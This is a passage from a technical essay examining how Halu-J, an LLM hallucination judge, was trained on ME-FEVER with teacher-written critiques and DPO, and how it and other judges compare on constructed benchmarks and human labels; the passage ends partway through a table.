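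ME-FEVER also doesn't train the judge on sources that disagree. The example prompt includes a warning that some passages may contradict each other, but GPT-4-Turbo was instructed not to contradict the original evidence. Search results do sometimes conflict, or seem to, as when FacTool had trouble with two published figures for Jupiter's density.

A trained model could also learn shortcuts from how the dataset was built. Every claim has exactly two irrelevant and four partially irrelevant passages, whereas the mix in real search results varies. An actress's biography is also easier to dismiss than the nearly relevant passages that a search engine usually returns. In the Aegean example, the three passages from FEVER have spaces before their commas and full stops, while the passages from GPT-4-Turbo have normal spacing. A model could also find the decisive passage by picking the oddly spaced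 one about the right subject. Testing Halu-J on the same passages with uniform spacing would show whether it does this.

The wording of the claims may offer another shortcut. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites an earlier finding that words such as "not" were strongly associated with the refuted label in FEVER, so a system that read only the claim could do as well as one that also read the evidence. Adding passages to ME-FEVER makes the evidence harder to read but does not remove this clue.

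Neutral claims are those without enough information to settle them. FEVER supplies no evidence for these claims, so there is no original passage around which to build the distractors. Wang and colleagues do not make clear in their description of the dataset what they used instead.

Some of the synthetic passages contain factual errors. Passage 6 in the Aegean example puts the Calypso Deep in the northeastern Aegean, but the trench is in the Ionian Sea, on the other side of Greece. This mistake doesn't affect the claim, but Halu-J learns to compare claims with passages, not to check whether the passages are true.

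### Learning from GPT-4-Turbo's critiques

To train Halu-J, Wang and colleagues needed sample critiques as well as labels. They had GPT-4-Turbo write the critiques, a common arrangement in which the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The teacher's prompt contained the claim, the passages and their types, the note explaining each trap, and the correct label, with an instruction to "stick to this label". The teacher had to use this information without revealing that it had it. The prompt included a warning against the word "mislead", because a judge in ordinary use would not know that someone had written a passage to deceive it.

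The teacher had to open each critique with a short statement of the verdict and then go through the passages one by one. In a second request, GPT-4-Turbo rearranged the text under Halu-J's headings without changing the reasoning, and the new opening no longer gave the verdict. The teacher therefore wrote the verdict before examining the evidence in writing, although the finished critique looks as if the model examined the evidence first.

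The researchers used 1,952 of these critiques for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to make each next token in sample responses more probable. They set aside another 709 training claims for a later stage. These numbers add up to 2,661, two fewer than the stated size of the training set. The researchers also added 1,840 critiques for claims with a single passage, so that Halu-J could handle those as well. GPT-4-Turbo also had the correct label when it wrote these critiques.

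Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on the 3,792 examples for 20 epochs, using four A100 GPUs. The training loss covered only the critique and label, so the model did not learn to write claims or evidence. Shuffling the evidence passages kept the model from relying on the position of the decisive one.

### Direct preference optimization

Training a model to imitate good answers doesn't teach it how they differ from bad ones, so Wang and colleagues added a round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to train chatbots on human preferences. DPO uses a single formula in place of the usual two steps, which were to train a separate model to predict which response people would prefer and then use reinforcement learning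 to raise the chatbot's predicted score.

For a prompt x with a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

> loss = −log σ( β log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)] )

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the chosen response, and π₀(c|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

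At the start the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the next update.

To make the pairs, Wang and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model 30 times on each of the 709 claims, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Each pair had one answer with the right label, marked as chosen, and one with a wrong label, marked as rejected. They could not make a pair from a claim that the model got right all 30 times. They then trained the model for three passes over the pairs, at a hundredth of the earlier learning rate, and the scores rose only slightly.

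The choice depended only on the label, although the loss covers the whole response. A carefully reasoned answer would be rejected if its final label was wrong, and a lucky guess could be chosen. The Aegean critique would have qualified as a chosen answer despite its false statement about the four background passages. Still, good reasoning should lead to the right label more often than bad reasoning, so the label gives some indirect information about the quality of the critique.

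Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, found both effects when they used pairs of this kind to train Con-J, a judge that picks the better of two answers. As training went on, GPT-4o rated Con-J's explanations as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. One test question asked how many metres a day soldiers had to build to finish a line. Con-J correctly chose 475 over 700, but its explanation described 700 as accurate.

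*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer decline under reinforcement learning. It measured what share of the reasons human experts gave for a preference also appeared in a judge's explanation. Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts lowered this share from 25% to 21%, while also rewarding matching reasons raised it to 37%. With the verdict-only reward, the proportion of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Halu-J's preference stage was short and used a different method, so it probably did less damage, if any. Si and colleagues (2025) rewarded their judge, FaithLens, for its explanations as well as its verdicts.

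Another weakness of DPO is that it can make the model less likely to write the good critique than before. The loss depends on the gap between the two ratios, so it also falls to 0.63 if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Ye and colleagues added a small term that rewards the chosen response directly, and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes the same addition. Wang and colleagues describe no such term for Halu-J.

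### Critiques written from a known answer

Giving a model the answer and asking for the reasoning predates Halu-J. *STaR* (2022) introduced this method as "rationalization" for questions that a model had failed to solve. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model writes an explanation that leads to this answer, and *STaR* removes the mark before training. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) still uses the method, with a prompt that supplies the correct answer, asks for reasoning with natural uncertainty, and forbids any hint that the answer was given.

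For Halu-J, this method let the researchers end every sample critique with the dataset's label and keep difficult claims that GPT-4-Turbo might have judged wrongly on its own. But a model can also argue for an answer it would never have reached itself. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a wrong one. The teacher reproduced the wrong answer 59% of the time, about 46 percentage points more often than random errors would explain. Where FEVER's label is mistaken, GPT-4-Turbo may likewise have written a persuasive critique for the wrong verdict, and Halu-J would have learned from it.

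Telling the teacher to hide the answer may not help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much seeing the answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each next token of its reasoning. On their scale, this dependence rose from 47.5 with an ordinary prompt to 52.5 when the prompt told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning looked more independent, though, because it contained slightly fewer words from the answer. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

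How much this harms the student is harder to establish. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 70% on a mathematics competition before training and 33% after training on reasoning written with the answer in view. But they note that the training questions included little mathematics of that kind, which could account for part of the fall. In a smaller experiment on open-ended questions, whether the teacher saw the answer made little difference. Students scored 45.2 after learning from reasoning written without the answer, 44.0 after learning from reasoning written with the answer visible, and 45.5 when the teacher was also told to hide it.

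Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, tested the method on judges, so their result is more relevant to Halu-J. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between two answers, using explanations written with the choice already known. The trained judge did as well as their best method on questions like those in its training data. On RewardBench, a separate test, it scored below the same model without this training.

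Mahan and colleagues suspect the cause was that the explanations differed from what Llama would have written, so Llama could imitate them on familiar questions but not on new ones. In another experiment that supports this, they trained the same model on GPT-4 explanations that reached the right verdict. It scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% after one round of training on its own explanations. Halu-J's first training stage combined the conditions of both experiments, since it used critiques written by another model that had the label.

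The harm may be smaller for Halu-J, because it has the decisive passage in front of it and only three labels to choose from, whereas a student solving a mathematics problem has to find a route to the answer. When a passage plainly contradicts a claim, GPT-4-Turbo would probably write much the same critique with or without the label. The difference should be greatest for misleading passages, because GPT-4-Turbo had a note explaining why each one was misleading and Halu-J does not. Halu-J may have learned to write as if it had recognised a misleading passage without learning how to recognise one. In ordinary use, it could then dismiss a passage that does count against its verdict.

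The teacher's extra information can also leak into the text. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes medical training examples that contained phrases such as "the ground truth says". A student trained on them corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for its teacher. After the researchers filtered out the contaminated examples, a new student corrected itself 0.15 times per response.

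An early remedy made the student's verdict depend more on its reasons. In *SCOTT* (2023), the teacher also writes explanations for wrong answers, and the student learns to give the answer that matches whichever explanation it is given. Peng and colleagues instead have the teacher outline steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", without specific results, before it writes the reasoning. This lowered the dependence on the answer from 47.5 to 33.3.

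Halu-J's preference training is also a partial remedy, because the model wrote both critiques in each pair without seeing the label. Mahan and colleagues found that this kind of training can repair much of the damage. After one round of training on GPT-4's explanations, their judge scored 69.6% on RewardBench, and two further rounds on its own explanations raised its score to 78.3%. Halu-J had much less of this training, with only 709 claims and a very low learning rate. To test whether showing GPT-4-Turbo the labels did any harm, researchers could have it write critiques without them, keep those with the right verdict, and train a second judge on the same claims.

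A critique can support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, compared the judges' explanations with their verdicts. When the verdict disagreed with the human label, about 66% of the explanations still supported the verdict. A reader checking Halu-J's work therefore has to compare the critique with the passages, as the Aegean example shows, and not just follow its argument.

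## How Halu-J performed on constructed tests

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers start with a correct statement and change it, or have a language model change it, so that they know the label from the start. Three of the six tests that Wang and colleagues ran on Halu-J (ME-FEVER, FEVER and HaluEval) use statements or answers made this way.

### Planting errors in HaluEval

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, built one of the best-known test sets. It contains 30,000 planted hallucinations, divided equally among question answering, dialogue and summarising, and 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people labelled. For question answering, the researchers gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a passage with the relevant facts, and asked for a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The prompt described four ways to go wrong:

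- contradict the passage;
- misunderstand the question;
- answer too generally or too specifically;
- give an answer that does not follow from the passage.

One example in the prompt is a question about which highway, also called the Midland Trail, drivers can take to reach Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The correct answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the sample hallucination is U.S. Highway 70.

Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two wrong answers to each question, then used a second prompt to ask it which one was correct. They kept the answer it picked, assuming it would be harder to detect.

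When ChatGPT later acted as the judge, it judged 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With facts from Wikipedia in the prompt, it reached 76.8%. The published error counts imply that, without those facts, it caught only about 38% of the planted errors and accepted about 87% of the correct answers. Newer judges do better. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 7% of HaluEval's correct answers.

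Some of ChatGPT's misses may not have been mistakes. Half were answers that misunderstood the question, a type of hallucination that Li and colleagues describe as factually correct but in conflict with the context. An answer that is too general can also be true. A judge of factuality could reasonably pass both types, but HaluEval counts them as hallucinations.

The planted answers also differ from the correct ones in ways unrelated to truth. The prompt allowed the planted answers to be about five words longer, and many of the correct answers are just a name or a number. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that choosing the shorter answer gives the correct one in 95.9% of HaluEval's pairs. People wrote the correct answers and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so the vocabulary differs too. A simple classifier using only which words an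 answer contained distinguished wrong answers from correct ones about 97% of the time.

*The Illusion of Progress* also found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers are longer than its faithful ones. The same is true of a set of financial questions that *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined, where hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. A detector trained on such data can score well by learning to recognise long answers. Halu-J was not trained on HaluEval, so it could not have learned this shortcut from it.

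### Halu-J's verdicts compared with GPT-4o's

Wang and colleagues used six tests, five of which supply one passage with each claim. The sixth, ME-FEVER, supplies several. People wrote ANLI's statements to fool a language model, while GPT-3 wrote WANLI's examples and people revised and labelled them. KBQA consists of the 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers in FacTool's test set, so its errors occurred naturally.

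The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the label. The researchers built Halu-J from Mistral. The last column gives the gap between Halu-J and GPT-4o in standard errors, a measure of chance variation that the next part explains.

| Test | Claims | Halu-J | GPT-4o | Mistral | Halu-J minus GPT-4o, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-FEVER | 1,238 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | +6.0 |
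| FEVER | not given | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | unknown |
| ANLI | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 | −2.0 |
| WANLI | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −2.7 |
| HaluEval | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −8.2 |
| KBQA | 233 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −2.2 |

Halu-J scores higher than GPT-4o only on the two tests whose claims come from FEVER, the source of its training claims. GPT-4o leads on the other four by 4 to 16 points. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Halu-J significantly outperforms open and closed models with both single and multiple passages. They are more accurate in their results section, where they write that GPT-4o did better on the single-passage tests other than FEVER.

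Halu-J's accuracy of 0.76 on KBQA is the same as that of a judge that passed every claim, because only 24% of the claims are false. Halu-J may still have caught some false claims while wrongly rejecting an equal number of true ones, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

Halu-J scored 8 points higher than Mistral on ANLI, HaluEval and KBQA, but no higher on WANLI. Its training therefore helped on some datasets other than FEVER, though not enough to match GPT-4o.

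The ME-FEVER result is the best evidence that Halu-J handles distracting passages well. GPT-4o scored 5 points lower on ME-FEVER than on FEVER, GPT-3.5-Turbo 6 points lower and Mistral 4 points lower, while Halu-J scored 1 point higher. The two tests may not contain the same claims, so these differences only roughly measure how much the extra passages affected scores.

GPT-4o may also have lost points because it did not know the dataset's conventions. In the prompt for the Aegean example, from the ME-FEVER test set, "Neutral" covers only partly supported claims, but FEVER's equivalent label covers any claim without enough evidence. A model that followed the prompt closely could therefore mislabel a claim the passages did not address. Halu-J, however, had learned the dataset's usage from thousands of examples. Testing GPT-4o with a corrected definition and a few labelled examples would show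 how much of the gap remains.

### How much of the difference could be chance

A judge's score depends partly on which claims happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which shows how far a score would typically vary if researchers drew other claims from the same source. For a judge that is right on a share p of n independent claims, it is:

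> standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

On ME-FEVER, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,238), or 0.8 percentage points, for Halu-J and 1.1 points for GPT-4o. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.3 points. Halu-J's lead of 8 points is therefore about six standard errors. Chance seldom produces a gap of more than two standard errors, so luck in the choice of claims can't explain this one.

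Preference training, the second stage of Halu-J's training, raised its ME-FEVER score from 0.90 to 0.91. That gain is slightly less than its standard error of 0.012. On ANLI, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.70, about half a standard error. Wang and colleagues cite both increases as evidence that preference training helps, but gains this small could easily be due to chance.

Both versions of Halu-J judged the same claims, so a more sensitive, paired comparison is possible. The gain on ME-FEVER is about 12 claims. If preference training corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled none, the improvement would almost certainly be real, but if it corrected 62 and spoiled 50, the improvement could well be chance. Miller recommends this method, which requires the results for each claim and not just the totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that averaging several answers to each question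 can make much smaller differences detectable.

The KBQA results are less certain than they appear in the table, because the 233 claims come from only 50 answers, and claims from the same answer are likely to be easy or hard together. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. Even a much smaller increase would bring GPT-4o's lead on KBQA below two standard errors.

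These calculations don't account for how the researchers built the tests. The six standard errors make it very likely that Halu-J would also beat GPT-4o on another 1,238 claims from ME-FEVER, but its results on HaluEval and WANLI better indicate how it would perform on unfamiliar material.

### Answers that the software could not read

Wang and colleagues asked every model to return a Python dictionary like Halu-J's, and counted as wrong any response that their software could not parse. This rule explains why Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.03 on FEVER, 0.02 on ANLI and 0.00 on WANLI, far below what guessing would score, even though it scored 0.63 on ME-FEVER.

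Llama's reasoning was much better than one would expect from those scores. GPT-4-Turbo graded the original text of the models' critiques from 1 to 100, so the formatting errors did not affect the grades. Llama's critiques averaged 76, above GPT-3.5-Turbo's 72.

This rule is defensible because an automatic system can't use a verdict it can't parse. But it combines formatting and judgment in one score, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many answers each model lost to formatting errors. Halu-J was trained on thousands of examples in the required format, so some of its lead over Mistral and the other small models may come from writing valid dictionaries more often rather than from judging claims better.

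### Whether sorting the evidence improves the verdict

Halu-J's designers expected it to judge better because it first sorts the passages by relevance. To test this sorting, they prompted a language model to read each of Halu-J's critiques and list the category Halu-J had given each passage. They then compared the list with the categories they had used to build ME-FEVER.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Passages sorted correctly | Critique score |
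|---|---|---|---|
| Halu-J | 0.91 | 68.11% | 83.90 |
| Halu-J before preference training | 0.90 | 66.89% | 82.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 61.43% | 85.85 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.81 | 59.29% | 72.35 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 51.22% | 61.30 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 47.57% | 76.15 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 52.32% | 66.40 |

Halu-J sorted the passages best, but it still put about a third of them in the wrong category. With eight passages, that is two or three mistakes in a typical critique, so the Aegean example, where it sorted all eight correctly, was better than usual.

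Each claim comes with seven to nine passages, four of which are partially irrelevant. A model that labeled every passage partially irrelevant would therefore be right between 44% and 57% of the time. Mistral's score of 51% is no better than this baseline.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable. The misleading passages are categorized as highly related, although they are not supposed to change the right answer. In the Aegean example, the passage about traders' perceptions of the two seas does not establish how far apart the seas are, so a judge could reasonably call it partially irrelevant and be marked wrong.

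In the table, models that sorted evidence better tended to reach more accurate verdicts, but there are exceptions. Mistral and Qwen sorted about equally well, yet Mistral's verdict accuracy was 0.78 and Qwen's was 0.49. Wang and colleagues conclude from Mistral's results that a model may not need to sort evidence accurately to reach the right verdict.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because the sorting and accuracy scores seem to come from different prompts. For the sorting test, the researchers showed the untrained models examples of Halu-J's critique format. The accuracy scores are the same as in the main test, which apparently used the plain prompt, so Mistral may have reached its 0.78 accuracy without sorting anything.

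An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect, could test whether sorting the evidence makes Halu-J more accurate. The researchers could train a second judge on the same claims and labels, with critiques that discuss the evidence but do not sort it. If that judge did worse on ME-FEVER, the lack of sorting would probably be the reason. Wang and colleagues report only one ablation, which removes preference training. Sorting and accuracy each rose by about a point with that training, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Comparing Halu-J with Mistral doesn't isolate the effect of sorting either, because training changed Halu-J's format, critiques and familiarity with FEVER all at once.

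Wang and colleagues also asked the untrained models to use Halu-J's critique format on ME-FEVER. Accuracy improved for some models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but in most cases it fell significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that a model needs training to use the format well.

That is plausible, but the scoring rule could also explain the results. A model writing a long critique with headings and quotations has more chances to produce an invalid Python dictionary, so some of the drops in score may be due to formatting errors. Llama may have improved because the example in the prompt helped it write dictionaries that the software could read. The experiment does show that telling a model to sort its evidence does not reliably improve its verdicts.

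### Grading the critiques

GPT-4-Turbo graded the critiques on whether they identified the relevant passages, compared them properly with the claim, stayed faithful to the evidence, and were complete and logical. GPT-4o's critiques scored 85.85, Halu-J's 83.90 and Mistral's 61.30.

The grader's prompt did not include the correct label, so a well-argued critique for the wrong verdict could score highly. This may be why GPT-4o came first despite being wrong about more of the claims. The criteria also favour Halu-J's way of writing. Under the first, a critique should state clearly whether each passage is relevant, which Halu-J was trained to do.

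To check GPT-4-Turbo's grading, some of the paper's authors scored critiques for 100 ME-FEVER items. Their scores correlated at 0.70 with GPT-4-Turbo's, though with 100 items the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.58 and 0.79. They may also have recognised their own model's headings as they scored.

Favouritism can also go undetected in a correlation. If GPT-4-Turbo scored every Halu-J critique five points too high, it would still rank those critiques in the same order, and the overall correlation might hardly change. Yet five points is more than twice the gap between the scores of Halu-J and GPT-4o.

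There is reason to suspect such a bias, because GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the critiques that Halu-J was first trained to imitate. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model favours other models trained on its writing. They trained copies of Mistral-7B, each on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. They then had the same three models compare the copies' answers to new questions.

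When GPT-4o and Gemini each judged both of their students, each gave its own student a win rate about 24% higher than the two judges' average for that student. The figure was 16% for Llama and Gemini, and practically zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was strongest for the smallest students and grew with the share of training data from the judge.

Halu-J is a small student model, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the critiques for its first stage of training, so this bias could have affected its score. The 83.90 may be too high relative to the scores of Mistral and Llama. The effect on the comparison with GPT-4o is harder to predict, because GPT-4o comes from the same family as the grader and may have benefited too. A fairer test would have the same critiques graded by another company's model, or by people who did not know which model wrote them.

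### How a faulty test can look convincing

The quality of a constructed test depends on the errors in it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test that went wrong without the statistics showing it. Judges received a text from the Turkish Wikipedia with one faithful and one hallucinated answer, both written by a language model. The test used HaluEval for comparison in English.

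One of the judges, GLM-5.2, scored about 0.64 on the Turkish items and 0.96 on the English ones, a gap that first appeared with 50 items and held up with 500. The cause seemed to be how GLM handled DeepSeek's writing, rather than the small amount of Turkish it had apparently seen in training. In a controlled experiment, GLM scored 0.61 when DeepSeek had written the hallucinations and 1.00 when Gemini had.

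Ballı then read the Turkish items. None of DeepSeek's hallucinations were usable. In 81% of cases, the text was the start of a conversational phrase such as "Of course", cut off after a couple of words. Another 12% were exact copies of the supposedly correct answer, so the judge had no right choice.

The cause was a five-token limit on responses. It was meant for the judges, which only had to answer "A" or "B", but the same code also ran DeepSeek when it wrote the hallucinations. Gemini used separate code without the limit. After Ballı raised the limit and tightened the instructions, 98.8% of DeepSeek's hallucinations were well formed, and GLM's score on them rose from 0.61 to 1.00.

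The meaning of those two scores is not entirely clear. Ballı calls them selection accuracy, but defines selection as whether a judge makes the same choice when the options' labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. The fault distorted both these scores and the share of items on which GLM chose the faithful answer, which rose less, from 0.845 to 0.99.

The study's title refers to the test oracle, a software engineering term for a method of deciding whether a program's output is correct. No cheap oracle exists for hallucinations that a language model writes freely, but simple edits are easier to check. Ballı took 50 sentences, had a program change a number in each, and deliberately made it skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20 failures at no cost. But such edits can look unnatural, and they cover only the kinds of error the programmer thought of.

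HaluEval and ME-FEVER both rely on text that is hard to check in this way. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's question-answering errors and chose which ones to keep, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the errors' quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed the instructions. Ballı also acknowledges not checking HaluEval's items. ME-FEVER is safer in one respect, because people wrote and labelled its claims, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote and filtered the misleading passages. If its filter missed passages that changed the correct answer, a judge that noticed the change would be marked wrong for a correct verdict.

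For tests like these, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any scores. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item. If only 10% are faulty, it takes 44 items to reach the same chance. A fault in 10% of ME-FEVER's items could in principle account for all of Halu-J's 8-point lead over GPT-4o.

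## Judges compared with human labels

ME-FEVER and HaluEval come with labels because their errors were planted. When models make errors on their own, people have to read the outputs and label them, and a judge is scored on how often it agrees with those labels. In recent tests, agreement is around 90% for short answers to questions with a known correct answer. It is lower for summaries and for answers based on long documents, partly because people disagree more with each other about longer texts.

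### Short answers with a known correct answer

Judging is easiest when a factual question comes with a reference answer. If the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference is "Jane Austen", the judge only has to check whether the model's answer names the same person.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used GPT-4o to label answers that six models gave in English and Arabic. To check these labels, a person fluent in both languages labelled 180 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them. GPT-4o had flagged exactly half of the sample, so chance agreement was 50%, and Cohen's kappa is (91.1 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.82. With only 180 answers, the true agreement could plausibly be from 87% to 95%. Only one person labelled the sample, so the test doesn't show how often two people would disagree.

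Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels on 1,853 answers to questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions. The labels agreed on 95.3% of the answers, and nearly all the disagreements were correct answers that GPT-5 mini marked as wrong. It marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong (about 83 answers) and 0.46% of the wrong answers as correct (about 4).

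Those false alarms would matter more if the model being judged made fewer mistakes. About half of the answers in this test were wrong. If a model got only 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong, GPT-5 mini, with the same judging error rates, would flag nearly all of those 100, along with about 77 correct answers. The measured error rate would be almost 18% instead of 10%, and more than two in five flags would be false alarms. When Fujikawa and Sato labelled their own data, they added a second check against a model's internal knowledge and discarded flagged answers that passed it.

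*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports even higher agreement. GPT-5 mini matched the majority verdict of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 answers to TriviaQA questions. The students also agreed closely with each other (Fleiss's kappa above 0.85), so the sample probably had few borderline answers.

Judge models already agreed closely with human labels on short answers before ChatGPT. In 2021, *TruthfulQA* trained a version of GPT-3 on human labels, and the model predicted further labels with 90% to 96% accuracy. It also judged 89.5% of human-written answers correctly, although its training data contained none.

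### Correct answers that say more than the reference

Suppose a model answers "Jane Austen, who published it in 1813". The date is correct but isn't in the reference. A judge instructed to accept only what the reference supports will flag this answer, while one instructed to look for false statements should pass it.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They collected 900 answers from three small models, and an annotator labelled each one for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. Seven judges then assessed the answers using two prompts, one based on faithfulness to the reference and one on factual correctness. The table adds up the results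 for three of these judges.

| Judge | Standard in the prompt | Agreement with the annotator | Correct answers flagged, of 499 | Wrong answers missed, of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 57% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 86% | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | Faithfulness | 70% | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | Factual correctness | 86% | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 86% | 84 | 43 |
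| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 88% | 54 | 58 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three-quarters of the correct answers, including 144 of the 147 that Mistral-7B wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most correct answers with the same prompt, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily apply the standard more strictly.

Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers to check that they had caused the flags. The share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%. Many of these flags are mistakes only if the aim is to find false statements, because the flagged answers do contain details that the reference doesn't support.

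Even with the better prompt, agreement was lower than in the tests by Alansari and colleagues and by Fujikawa and colleagues. One likely reason is that the annotator could look up details outside the reference, while the judges had to rely on memory. Agreement was lowest for Mistral-7B's answers, which were longer and so probably contained more details to check. Still, the judges came fairly close to human performance. GPT-5.4's kappa reached 0.78 on Llama-3-8B's answers, compared with 0.81 between the two people.

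The choice of labels also affects research on other detectors, because researchers often use a judge's verdicts or a word-overlap score such as ROUGE as the correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the scores of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9% when labels came from a language model judge instead of ROUGE.

### Claims and summaries

Longer outputs are harder to label. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label 200 claims from the FActScore data. The judge, GPT-5 nano, agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. With only 200 claims, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The judge seems to have agreed with each student about as often as the students agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that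 the judge or the students were usually right.

Tamber and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human labels on four sets of summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy for GPT-4o with Luo and colleagues' prompt, o3-mini with the FACTS Grounding prompt, and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter detector trained for this task.

| Test set | Who wrote the summaries | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Bespoke-MiniCheck |
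|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | Summarisers from before ChatGPT | 80.4% | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| RAGTruth, summaries only | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | 85.1% | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| TofuEval, meetings only | GPT-3.5 and open models | 81.6% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| FaithBench | Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 68.8% | 55.7% |
| Average | | 77.4% | 75.0% | 73.5% |

GPT-4o averaged 77.4%, the highest of any judge or detector that had no labelled examples of the same article. Larger models generally did better. With Luo and colleagues' prompt, for example, Qwen 2.5 averaged 65.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.3% with 72 billion.

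FaithBench is deliberately hard. It uses 75 articles chosen because existing detectors disagreed most often about their summaries, so GPT-4o's score of 62.5% doesn't indicate how it would do on ordinary summaries. GPT-4o with this same prompt was also one of those detectors, which probably lowered its score further. The best result on FaithBench without labelled examples is 68.8%, from o3-mini, which was not used to choose the articles.

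Newer judges have done well on a different test from FaithBench. *DocScope* (2026) compared judges with human labels for whether individual facts were consistent with a source. Kappa was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. A judge can match the combined human label better than the annotators match each other, because combining several people's labels removes some of their individual mistakes. Because the tests differ, these scores don't show how the newer models would do on FaithBench's disputed summaries.

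### FaithJudge and the value of labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues raised the FaithBench score with a method called FaithJudge. Each article in FaithBench has ten summaries, each written by a different model. To judge one summary, FaithJudge shows the judge the other nine, along with the hallucinations that annotators marked in them, the related passages in the article, and the annotators' labels. FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with o3-mini as the judge.

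FaithBench has three labels for hallucinations. "Unwanted" means the summary contradicts the article or adds something without support. "Benign" means the added information isn't in the article but is supported by general knowledge, like the 1889 opening year in the Eiffel Tower example. "Questionable" covers unclear cases. The table shows how FaithJudge classified all 750 summaries.

| Human label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
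|---|---|---|---|
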